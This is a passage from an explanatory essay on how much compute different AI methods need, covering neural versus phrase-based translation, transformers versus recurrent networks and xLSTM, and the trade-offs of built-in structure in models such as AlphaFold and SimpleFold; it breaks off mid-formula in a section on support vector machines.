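Neural systems also needed more compute to run. Wu and colleagues say that they are generally much slower than phrase-based systems because they have so many connections, and that the amount of computation is sometimes prohibitive. To make its translation service fast enough, Google used less precise arithmetic and ran the system on its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for neural networks.

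A worked example gives a rough idea of how much more compute neural translation used than phrase-based translation. A neural system with 1,024 units per layer and a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, keeping four candidate translations at each step, would use about 23 billion FLOP to translate a 25-word sentence. The phrase-based systems of Buck and colleagues kept up to 5,000 partial translations at each stage of the search. If each partial translation took 1,000 operations, a search with 25 stages would take 125 million operations, nearly 200 times fewer than the neural system. If each took 10,000 operations, the neural system would still use about 20 times as many.

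The phrase-based method also needed a terabyte of memory, which few machines had in 2013. But hardware designers could speed up the neural networks more, because multiplying large tables of numbers is easy to split among thousands of small processors, whereas the speed of looking up scattered entries in a huge table depends mostly on how quickly the memory responds.

### When one model does many jobs

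Dedicated translation systems later moved from recurrent networks to the transformer, and in 2025 and 2026 they compete with general language models. The compute for translation is hard to define for these general models, because the same training run also teaches them to program, tutor and help with search.

Suppose a dedicated translation system takes 10²⁰ FLOP to train and 10⁹ FLOP per word to run, while a general model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹¹ FLOP per word to run. Each translates a trillion words, which make up 1% of the general model's work.

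| Training compute charged to translation | General model's total | Compared with the dedicated system |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | about 10²⁵ FLOP | about 9,200 times as much |
| 1%, its share of use | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | about 180 times as much |
| None, since the developer would train the model anyway | 10²³ FLOP | about 90 times as much |

Each method suits a different question. Someone building a translator from scratch has to supply all the training compute, while a company that already has a general model only has to decide whether translating with it is worth 100 times the compute per word.

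Dedicated translation systems also require more compute in total as they cover more languages. A hundred languages make 9,900 pairs, counting each direction separately. Training a system for every pair would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in this example, only a tenth of what the general model needs. In practice, one dedicated network can cover many languages, which would reduce the total. A fair comparison therefore requires specifying which tasks both sides must perform, and for general models that list is long and keeps changing.

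### The three comparisons

The evidence is stronger for language modelling than for translation, because researchers trained neural and statistical language models on the same text and gave them the same test. For translation, nobody seems to have looked for the smallest network that matches a good phrase-based system. The table shows the new method's compute relative to the old one's, mostly as estimates from the calculations above.

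| Change | Same-result compute | Compute at adoption | Later frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram to neural language models, 2003–2016 | Thousands of times as much on the same text | About 5 million times as much as counting the same text; about 5,000 times as much as the largest web n-gram model | Far higher still; training compute for the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020 alone |
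| Phrase-based to recurrent neural translation, 2014–2016 | Unknown at the level of the 2014 baseline; the old method had no practical way to reach the 2016 level | Much more for training; perhaps 20 to 200 times as much for running | Higher, by an amount that depends on how much of a general model's training counts as translation |

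## Do transformers need less compute than the recurrent networks they replaced?

Transformers probably need several times less training compute than the recurrent networks they replaced, at least for translating and predicting text. The first transformers beat Google's best recurrent translation systems with an estimated sixth or so of the training compute. Later experiments suggest that the advantage grows with scale, though the largest published figures for it are extrapolated from very small networks. Newer recurrent designs may have closed the gap.

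Transformers and recurrent networks are both deep learning methods, so the switch from one to the other took place within a paradigm. It is still a useful case because researchers have trained both on the same data at many model sizes, which nobody seems to have done for the changes between paradigms.

### One word at a time or all at once

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a summary of what it has read, in the form of a list of numbers. At each word it computes

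new summary = F(old summary, current word)

where F is the same learned function every time. The network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Anything it needs from the first word of a 25-word sentence also has to survive 24 updates of a summary that never gets any bigger.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this chain with self-attention, which connects every word directly to every other. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To update a word, it multiplies the word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It does this for every word in the text, then converts the scores into weights and averages the values:

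weight of word i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all words)

output = sum of weight × value over all words

(Before this step, it divides each score by the square root of the lists' length, because long lists would otherwise give extreme weights.) If "broke" scores 2 with "cup" and 0 with "shelf" in "the cup fell off the shelf and broke", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, ignoring the other words. The new numbers for "broke" therefore mostly carry information about the cup.

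Within a transformer layer, no word's output depends on another word's output, so a chip can compute them all at once. This helps during training, when the whole text is already known, and when the model processes its input, but a trained translation model still generates its translation one word at a time.

Self-attention doesn't save much arithmetic by itself. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, counted the multiplications that one layer needs for each step of its input. With u units in the layer and n steps in the text or recording, the counts are

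LSTM: u × (8u + 5)

transformer: u × (12u + 2n + 11)

With 512 units and 1,000 steps, that comes to 2.1 million multiplications per step for the LSTM and 4.2 million for the transformer. The transformer does twice as much arithmetic but can still finish much sooner. Suppose a chip performs 10 trillion multiplications per second, and each operation that must wait for the previous one takes at least 5 microseconds, however small it is. The LSTM's 1,000 steps then take 5 milliseconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only 0.2 milliseconds. The transformer needs about 0.4 milliseconds for its arithmetic, and only a handful of its operations must run in order, so it finishes in about a tenth of the time.

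The LSTM can make up for this by processing many texts at once. With 24 texts, it fills the idle time and still takes about 5 milliseconds in total, while the transformer takes about 10. But Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts a chip can process together. The transformer's speed advantage therefore depends on the hardware as well as on the two designs.

Vaswani and colleagues also estimate that a self-attention layer takes about n² × u operations and a recurrent layer about n × u², where n is the number of words in the text and u is the number of units in the layer. By this count, self-attention takes fewer operations whenever n is smaller than u, and about a twentieth as many for 25 words and 512 units. However, the count covers only the comparisons between words. It leaves out producing the queries, keys and values, and running the small ordinary network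 that follows each attention step, which together take nearly all of the transformer's arithmetic for a short sentence.

### The gain in translation

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) compares the training compute and BLEU scores of transformers and their rivals, and the table shows its figures for the recurrent systems. The scores for Google's LSTM system are slightly higher than those in the previous section because they were measured after an extra round of reinforcement learning. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

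| Test | Recurrent system | Transformer | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Google LSTM: 24.6 BLEU, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Base: 27.3 BLEU, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7 |
| English–German | Mixture of experts: 26.0 BLEU, 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Base, as above | 6 |
| English–German | Google LSTM ensemble: 26.3 BLEU, 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Base, as above | 55 |
| English–French | Google LSTM: 39.9 BLEU, 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Large: 41.8 BLEU, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 |
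| English–French | Mixture of experts: 40.6 BLEU, 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Large, as above | 5 |
| English–French | Google LSTM ensemble: 41.2 BLEU, 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | Large, as above | 48 |

The transformer has the higher score in every row. (The paper gives the large model's French score as 41.8 in its table but 41.0 in its text. The lower score would still beat both single systems, though not the ensemble.)

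Comparisons with ensembles overstate how much compute the transformer saved. Google's English-to-French ensemble used about eight times as much compute as a single network and scored only 1.2 BLEU points higher. A larger single LSTM might have reached the same score with less compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses these ensemble figures to put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. The lower figure compares the base model with an English–German ensemble that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the study misidentifies as the best English–French rival. The base model used about 23 times less compute than that ensemble and beat it by 27.3 to 26.4. On English–French, however, the base model scored 38.1, below every rival in the table. The upper figure compares the large model's 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with 1.2 × 10²¹ for a French ensemble, a ratio of 52. Both ensembles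 consisted of convolutional networks, so neither figure compares transformers with recurrent networks.

The single systems give a better estimate of the gain, but the transformers that beat them were also clearly more accurate, so a smaller transformer might have been enough to match them. Vaswani and colleagues tested a version with half the base model's width and 28 million parameters instead of 65 million, and it scored 1.3 points lower on their development sentences. If the difference was the same on the German test, it would have scored about 26.0, still above Google's LSTM, with about 43% of the base model's compute. The gain over the LSTM would then be about 16-fold.

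In the table's French results, the large transformer beat Google's LSTM with a sixth of its compute, while the base model used 1/42 as much and scored below the LSTM. A transformer that only matched the LSTM would therefore probably have needed roughly 6 to 42 times less compute.

These figures are really estimates of chip time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by a guess at how fast each type of GPU ran. For the base model this was 12 hours on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second:

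43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The assumed speed is probably too high. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the large model's 300,000-step training run came to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ in the table. If the estimates for recurrent systems are too high by the same factor, the ratios don't change. But the chips running recurrent networks may have been idle more often, because these networks have to process each sentence in order. If those chips were only half as busy as the ones running transformers, a sevenfold saving in chip time would be a 3.5-fold saving in operations.

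### Does the advantage grow with scale?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. For a given number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well. This fits their designs, because an LSTM must compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly.

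The comparison was based on model size rather than compute. For short texts, size and compute are closely related because both designs perform roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. But Kaplan and colleagues also tested recurrent transformers, which use the same parameters several times and so need more compute per parameter. These performed slightly better for their size.

Droppo and Elibol, who worked at Amazon, compared the designs by compute, using 23,000 hours of voice commands. Their networks learned to predict the next ten slices of sound. For each design they fitted the curve

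L = L₀ + (K/C)^α

where L is the prediction error, C the training compute, L₀ the error that no network can avoid, K a constant and α the scaling exponent. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. To halve the avoidable error, an LSTM needed about 64 times as much compute and a transformer about 34 times as much.

LSTMs did better at small sizes in these experiments. Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to become more efficient than LSTMs as the networks grew, but they projected this crossover from the slopes of the curves. They measured only how well the networks predicted sound, and left open how that would affect speech recognition.

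Gundlach and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for text. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. To treat the designs equally, they tried eight learning rates (how far each training step changes the network) at each of 11 sizes and chose the best for both. They then subtracted an unavoidable error of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute.

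| Where they compared the designs | How many times more compute the LSTM needed |
|---|---|
| Avoidable error of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Avoidable error of 2.5 | 29 |
| Typical compute of leading models in 2017 | about 77 |
| Typical compute in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 |

The 352-fold gain is for a transformer built with 2017 components and trained with the balance of model size and text that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Later work found that this balance gives large models too little text. Correcting it multiplies the gain by a further 3.7, to about 1,300-fold.

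The gap widens because the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Each time the 2017-style transformer's compute rises tenfold, the gap grows by a factor of

10^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.1.

The speech exponents give a factor of only 1.5. The budgets of 2023 are about seven powers of ten larger than those of the small experiments, and over that range the gap would grow about 200-fold at the text rate but about 18-fold at the speech rate. Speech and text are different tasks, so the speech rate isn't a correction to the text rate. But two careful studies that both favour transformers can still imply very different advantages at scale.

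### How far to trust the extrapolation

Even the 29-fold gap goes beyond what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to get within 2.5 of the unavoidable error. Their largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, so by the usual rule it used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 7.9-fold gap is within the range of the experiments, so I put much more weight on it than on the others.

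The project's final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The writer of an Epoch AI newsletter talked to the first author and got the impression that the project was short of compute. The writer also points out that if the gains depend on scale, how they depend on it might change too.

The experiments also used unusual LSTMs, each with a single layer and a table for scoring the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest LSTM, which was 384 units wide, the table held 19.3 million (50,257 × 384) of the 20.5 million parameters, so about 94% of the arithmetic went into scoring the vocabulary and only 6% into the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, the table held about 44% of the parameters. As an LSTM gets wider, the recurrent layer grows faster than the table, so the LSTM's errors might fall at a different rate at larger sizes.

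Gundlach and colleagues had good reason to use one layer, since two layers did worse at every size they tested and gave a lower exponent. But the best number of layers probably rises with size. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. By that rule, an LSTM 2,048 units wide should have eight layers, as many as the encoder and decoder of Google's translation system each had. So extending the one-layer curve to 2023 compute budgets compares transformers with a design that nobody would have built at that size.

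Two other choices may have affected the gap between the transformers and the LSTMs. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably made the gap look smaller, because the transformers had little chance to benefit from distant text, where Kaplan and colleagues found the advantage of transformers. Training traced the LSTMs' errors back over only 32 tokens, which may have kept them from learning longer patterns and probably made the gap look larger.

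The assumed unavoidable error of 1.9 worries me less than the tuning of the LSTMs. Other studies of similar text put the error between about 1.7 and 2.0, and Gundlach and colleagues found that values from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little. The transformer exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 found by independent work on similar data, but there is very little research on how LSTMs scale. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a similar effort might improve the LSTM results.

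Some earlier research also points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies by Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), which found that changing the architecture or training method hardly changed the exponents. If the exponents are equal, the transformer's advantage is a constant factor, however much compute people use. But the 2022 study measured how translation improves with more data, and two designs could improve equally fast with data while needing different amounts of compute.

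The translation results partly check the extrapolation because they come from full-sized systems. In 2017 the transformer's gain over Google's LSTM on the German test was about 7- to 16-fold, well below the 77-fold gain that the extrapolation gives for that year. Translation is a different task, and Google's system had attention between its encoder and decoder, while the LSTMs in the scaling experiments had none. Much of the 77-fold gap might therefore come from those LSTMs having no attention, which a recurrent network can have without being a transformer.

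### The return of recurrence

Self-attention takes a lot of compute on long texts because it compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work of a recurrent network but quadruples the number of comparisons. Droppo and Elibol calculate that the comparisons take more arithmetic than the rest of a layer once the text has more than six times as many tokens as the layer has units, or about 25,000 tokens for a layer with 4,096 units.

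This has revived interest in recurrent networks. Newer designs such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM avoid the old need to train one word at a time. In simplified form, they update their memory by the rule

memory = f × old memory + new information

where f sets how much of the old memory to keep. After three words, the memory is

f₃f₂ × new₁ + f₃ × new₂ + new₃.

In a standard LSTM, f depends on the previous summary, so the network must finish each word before computing the next f. If f depends only on the input words, a chip can compute every f at the start and then compute the sums in parallel. The network can then train quickly on a GPU, as a transformer can, but its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

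The best evidence on compute is *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025). They trained 380 xLSTM networks and 292 transformers on the same web text, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every compute budget in this range, the best xLSTM had a lower prediction error than the best transformer. The largest runs used hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as the LSTM runs of Gundlach and colleagues, so this comparison requires far less extrapolation.

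Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTMs reach lower error than transformers for the same compute because they can be larger. When each design made the best use of its compute, networks of the same size had about the same error. An xLSTM uses less compute to relate words to one another, so the same compute can train a larger network. As the passages grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best size for a transformer fell because more of its compute went into attention, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed.

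If this explanation is right, the xLSTM's advantage should depend on the length of the text relative to the width of the network. The main experiments used passages of 8,192 tokens. By Droppo and Elibol's count, comparing words at that length adds about 180% to the other arithmetic in a layer with 768 units, but only about 33% in one with 4,096. The advantage may therefore shrink as networks get wider, unless the texts also get longer.

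There are other reasons for caution. The transformers used the 2023 Llama 2 design, and both designs used training settings from an earlier xLSTM model. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. The study also measured average prediction error, which might not reveal a weakness at recalling exact details from far back in a text. A fixed-size memory has to lose some of those details, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every token.

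Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some self-attention layers, so they need less compute than a pure transformer on long texts but can still look up earlier tokens directly. They had reached billions of parameters by the time of the xLSTM study, which describes itself as the first systematic comparison of scaling in transformers and in networks whose compute grows linearly with text length.

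It isn't clear whether any of these designs beats transformers at the largest scales. The biggest training run in the xLSTM study used less than half of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the Gundlach study, gives that figure as the typical frontier for 2025, and the very largest models use far more. Nobody seems to have published an equally controlled test at that level for xLSTM, Mamba, RWKV or the hybrids.

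The case for recurrence is stronger for running a model than for training one. To write each new word, a transformer compares it with all the earlier ones, so the compute per word rises as the text gets longer. A recurrent network does the same amount of work for every word. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTMs ran faster than transformers of the same size, and that the difference grew with the length of the text. A company whose model reads and writes very long documents might therefore save compute with a recurrent network, even if training it took as much compute as training a transformer.

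## Why do methods with less built-in structure tend to need more data and compute?

A method with little built-in structure has to learn from examples what a more structured method assumes, and this takes more data and compute. A structured method that assumes something false learns quickly and then stops improving, so a method with fewer assumptions can overtake it. If the assumption is true, the structured method may stay ahead however much compute people use.

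Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias because it favours some solutions before the method has seen any data. Examples include the n-gram model's rule that only the last few words matter and DENDRAL's chemistry rules.

### Ten inputs out of a thousand

Suppose a program has to predict the rent of a flat from 1,000 facts, only ten of which affect the rent. If its designer specifies those ten, the program has ten weights to estimate. Otherwise it has 1,000, most of them for irrelevant facts such as the landlord's birthday. With data on only 15 flats, some irrelevant facts will match the rents by chance, and the program can't distinguish them from relevant ones such as floor area. It needs data on many more flats to rule out these coincidences.

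Thompson and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind, with 10 relevant inputs out of 1,000 and random noise, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Their "oracle" model used only the 10 relevant inputs, while an unrestricted model used all 1,000. A regularised model also used all 1,000, but with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The table shows how many observations each model needed to reach the same performance. The last column is the number of observations times the number of inputs, a rough guide to the arithmetic in one pass over the data.

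| Model | Inputs | Observations needed | Values to process in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The right 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Regularised | All 1,000, with a penalty | 175 | 175,000 |
| Unrestricted | All 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |

The unrestricted model needs 100 times as much data as the oracle because it has 100 times as many weights. Either model's typical error is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of observations, so the error is the same for 10 weights and 15 observations as for 1,000 weights and 1,500 observations.

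A fourth model, the "expert", used nine of the ten relevant inputs and one irrelevant one. At first it learned faster than the regularised model, but it stopped improving because more data could not make up for the missing input, and the regularised model overtook it. If the ten relevant inputs are equally important, the missing one accounts for a tenth of the variation in the answer.

Regularisation saves much more data than compute. The regularised model needs about 12 times as many observations as the oracle, but each observation contains 100 times as many inputs, so one pass over the data takes about 1,200 times as much arithmetic. It also usually needs many passes, and several complete fits to choose the penalty's strength.

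The difference grows with the number of possible inputs. When s of d possible inputs are relevant, the regularised model's error after n observations is proportional to √(s × log d / n). Going from 1,000 possible inputs to a million doubles log d, so the model needs only twice as many observations to reach the same error. But each observation is then 1,000 times as long, so one pass over the data takes 2,000 times as much arithmetic.

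### The fourth-power argument

Thompson and colleagues argue that deep networks resemble a regularised model. Many have more parameters than training examples, which makes them very flexible. NoisyStudent, the leading image recogniser at the time, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million ImageNet images. The training procedure itself keeps these networks from fitting every chance pattern in the data.

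If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of examples n, training compute grows at least as n², because it depends on parameters times examples. In statistical theory, the typical error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and four times as many parameters, and therefore at least 16 times as much compute. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

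The oracle model also needs four times as many examples to halve its error, but it keeps the same ten weights, so its compute only quadruples. Under these assumptions, the compute gap between the two kinds of model widens as the required accuracy rises.

Thompson and colleagues then estimated the actual powers from published results, drawing on 1,058 papers. The last column follows from the powers.

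| Task | Power | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times as much |
| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| ImageNet, operations in one pass through the network | 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) | about 500 times (130 to 15,000) |
| ImageNet, chip capacity used in training | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
| Detecting objects, finding names in text, translation | about 50 | about 10¹⁵ times |

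The higher powers are very uncertain because each is the reciprocal of a small fitted slope. A power of 50 corresponds to a slope of 0.02, so the error falls by only 4.5% when compute rises tenfold. If the true slope were 0.03, the power would be 33, and halving the error would take 10¹⁰ times as much compute instead of 10¹⁵. Mistakes in estimating each system's compute tend to flatten the fitted slope and so raise the power.

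Some of these errors can't fall to zero either. Thompson and colleagues list a translation error of 54.4% for the best system, which appears to be 100 minus a BLEU score of 45.6. Even an excellent translation scores well below 100, because good translators choose different words. Counting the whole gap as error therefore makes progress appear to require much more compute than it does.

The fits also combine systems that different teams built in different years with different methods. Compute explains 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, and adding a time trend explains another 12%. An exponential curve fits the data roughly as well as a power law, but cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10⁵ times as much compute according to the power law and about 10¹³ times as much according to the exponential curve.

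Experiments that train one design at many sizes avoid some of these problems. The transformer exponents in the previous section correspond to powers of about 5 for speech and 11 for text, which are above the theoretical minimum but far below 50. The minimum also depends on how performance is measured, and the same argument gives a power of 2 if the measure is based on the mean squared error instead of its square root.

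### Turning symmetry on and off

The simulation compares models with true and false assumptions, but its answer is a simple weighted sum. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested a true assumption in large networks. The assumption was that the laws of physics work the same way wherever objects are and whichever way they face. A network with this symmetry built in is called equivariant. If f is the network and g a rotation, then

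f(rotated scene) = rotated f(original scene), or f(g·x) = g·f(x).

An ordinary network that has learned how a north-facing block falls still has to learn how an east-facing block falls.

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes of 3 to 10 solid objects that fell and collided. From two successive moments, a network had to predict where everything would be at the next. They trained ordinary and equivariant transformers of various sizes, using 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget C:

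ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every compute budget. Solving the two equations for equal error shows that the ordinary network needs about 21 times as much compute to match an equivariant network trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 9 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

These curves imply that the advantage of built-in symmetry would disappear at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but that is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. The two exponents are also statistically compatible with being equal, and if they are equal, the advantage stays the same factor at any compute budget.

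The equivariant network's lead grew considerably when the networks had the same compute but fewer distinct training scenes. Brehmer and colleagues then trained the ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of its scenes, a technique known as data augmentation. After thousands of passes over a small set of scenes, it matched the equivariant network. The ordinary network could therefore learn the symmetry from a small number of scenes if it had enough compute to train on altered copies.

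These savings are calculated as if both networks ran equally efficiently on a chip. The equivariant network uses many small operations, which GPUs run inefficiently, and training times differed by up to a factor of 10 between networks with the same operation count. A tenfold slowdown would cancel the ninefold saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The ordinary network also had some built-in structure. Both networks treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and had to move each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that substantially improved the results in early tests. So the experiment measures the value of adding one more true assumption to a network that already has several. It covers only one task, and Brehmer and colleagues note that more specialised designs do better on it than either network.

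### Proteins with less geometry

AlphaFold 2, a 2021 program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. Its network has a lot of biology and geometry built in. It starts from an alignment, a list of related proteins lined up position by position, because positions that change together during evolution often touch. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates each entry using every possible third amino acid, since the three distances have to form a triangle. It also gives each amino acid its own orientation in space, which builds in rotational symmetry.

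Its successor, AlphaFold 3, uses the alignment less and drops the orientations and the rotational symmetry (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). Part of the network instead learns to turn randomly scattered atoms into a plausible molecule by removing the randomness step by step. Simplifying the equivalent part of AlphaFold 2 had reduced its accuracy only modestly, and orientations designed for amino acids were awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicted both single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 trained on complexes.

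The developers changed many things at once, so this doesn't show that symmetry was holding AlphaFold 2 back. But they largely kept the table of pairs and its 48 rounds of updates, which still dominate the network, so dropping the symmetry probably didn't change the compute per pass much. The new system also tended to produce neat shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues corrected this by training it on predictions from the older AlphaFold-Multimer, in which such parts are shown as loose loops, so the new system learned some of the older model's behaviour from its training data.

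Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) went further with *SimpleFold*, a network developed at Apple that consists of standard transformer blocks and has no alignment, pair table, triangle updates or built-in rotational symmetry. It learns this symmetry from randomly rotated proteins. The table compares it with AlphaFold 2 and with ESMFold, which keeps the pair table but replaces the alignment with a protein language model, trained to predict amino acids as ordinary language models predict words. The scores measure how closely predicted shapes match real ones on two standard tests, where 1 is a perfect match.

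| Model | Parameters | FLOP per pass, 256 amino acids | CASP14 score | CAMEO22 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | 31 trillion | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 3.4 trillion | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| SimpleFold, smallest | 94 million | 0.07 trillion | 0.611 | 0.803 |
| SimpleFold, largest | 2.9 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.720 | 0.837 |

An assumption can reduce how much a network has to learn but still take a lot of compute to apply. Here the structured network needs far more compute per pass. For 256 amino acids, AlphaFold 2's table has 65,536 entries, one for each pair, and combining each pair with every possible third amino acid gives about 17 million triples to consider.

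But SimpleFold needs more compute for a complete prediction, because it normally takes 500 passes to move the atoms into place, while AlphaFold 2 takes three or four. The largest SimpleFold uses about 690 trillion FLOP in total, and AlphaFold 2 uses 90 to 120 trillion. On one GPU, SimpleFold took 37 seconds for a protein of 256 amino acids and AlphaFold 2 took 8. For 1,024 amino acids, both took about 111 seconds, because the number of triples AlphaFold 2 processes grows with the cube of the protein's length.

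SimpleFold's lower score on CASP14, the harder test, seems to come more from the missing alignment than from the missing geometry. ESMFold, which also lacks an alignment but keeps most of the geometry, scores slightly worse than SimpleFold there, though better on CAMEO22. An alignment is a piece of built-in structure, but it also provides extra evidence about the particular protein. Scale hasn't made up for losing it so far. The largest SimpleFold uses nearly twice the compute per pass and more than four times the training data of the next largest, but scores only 0.008 higher on CASP14, still 0.125 below AlphaFold 2.

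SimpleFold also depends on its more structured predecessors. It trained on about 160,000 structures from laboratory experiments, and its largest version added nearly 9 million predicted by other models, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Its input comes from a protein language model with 3 billion parameters, which took additional compute to train. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models take about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain transformer can learn much of what the structured models learned, but not that it could have done so before them with the same data.

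One of AlphaFold 2's assumptions did limit it. Its training treats every protein as having a single correct shape, but real proteins move. Wang and colleagues compared predictions of flexibility with simulations of moving proteins and found a correlation of 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. The triangle updates didn't cause this gap, since AlphaFlow keeps AlphaFold 2's network and retrains it to produce many shapes. After further training on the simulations, AlphaFlow reached 0.48, slightly ahead of a SimpleFold trained the same way.

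### Should structure come out as compute grows?

In *Stanford CS25*, a lecture he gave while working at OpenAI, Hyung Won Chung argued that the right amount of structure depends on how much compute is available. Like Sutton, he thinks that a structured method does better when compute is scarce but later falls behind a less structured one. A method with even less structure takes longer still to pull ahead. He therefore recommends that researchers add the structure they need at today's level of compute and remove it when they have more. He thinks they rarely remove it, because removing a component, unlike adding a clever one, usually doesn't lead to a publication.

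His examples come from the history of the transformer. BERT, a 2018 language network, was designed only to label text, such as marking a review as positive, and not to produce it. This made the problem much easier and raised scores on the tests of the time, but the design was little use once people wanted general systems that write. His other example is the original transformer, which has separate parameters for the input and the output. That suits translation, where the two are in different languages. GPT-style models use one set of parameters for both, which makes more sense in a conversation, where each answer becomes part of the next input.

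Chung sketched his curves without measurements and presented the argument as his opinion. The curves match the expert model in the simulation, which levelled off because it left out something relevant. BERT is a clear example of such a limit, since more compute won't enable a network that only assigns labels to write a paragraph. But removing structure doesn't always raise the compute needed at first. Transformers dropped the recurrent network's word-by-word summary and still needed less training compute to match its performance.

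The sketches also leave out the oracle model, which has more structure than the other models and keeps improving with more data. It needs a hundredth of the unrestricted model's data at every level of accuracy, because its assumption excludes only wrong answers. Similarly, a network with built-in rotational symmetry loses nothing by being unable to represent a world in which blocks fall differently when they face east. The best reason to remove a true assumption is that it takes a lot of compute or is hard to extend to new cases, as AlphaFold's orientations were.

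This may be why structure has lasted better in physics than in language. People know exactly how rotating a scene changes it, but nobody has a complete set of rules for English, so a language model with hand-written grammar is likely to resemble the expert model. Thompson and colleagues mention that methods using engineering and physics knowledge were already beating deep learning at recognizing known objects, such as vehicles.

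There is still little evidence on whether a true assumption gives a constant advantage. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms and have different degrees of rotational symmetry built in. The scaling exponents clearly depended on the architecture, unlike in the falling-block experiment, so the advantage of one design over another changes with compute.

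## When has a cheaper method displaced a more compute-hungry one?

The clearest case is word2vec, a way of representing the meanings of words. In 2013 it used about a ninth of the compute of an earlier kind of neural network and gave better results, and the field adopted it. But word2vec is a component of language systems, not a new paradigm. Support vector machines took less compute to train than comparable neural networks but far more to use. Machine-learning weather forecasts take much less compute than simulations, but forecasters still run the simulations.

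### What counts as displacement

A method counts here if the field adopted it in place of an older one and it used less compute than the older one at the time. A method that won by using more compute doesn't count, even if it later needed less.

Transformers pass this test, but they were not a change of paradigm because they replaced another kind of deep network. Three earlier methods saved compute but weren't changes of paradigm either. Harpy won its contest with a third of the compute its closest rival used, early hidden Markov models used less compute but lost some accuracy, and expert systems saved compute by narrowing a search that was already symbolic.

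### Support vector machines

Neural networks lost much of their popularity after the mid-1990s, and many researchers turned to shallower methods, above all the support vector machine. This sorts inputs into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the training examples on either side. Only the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the result, and these are the support vectors. To classify a new input x, the program computes

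score = α₁y₁K(s₁, x) + α₂y₂K(s₂, x) + … + b

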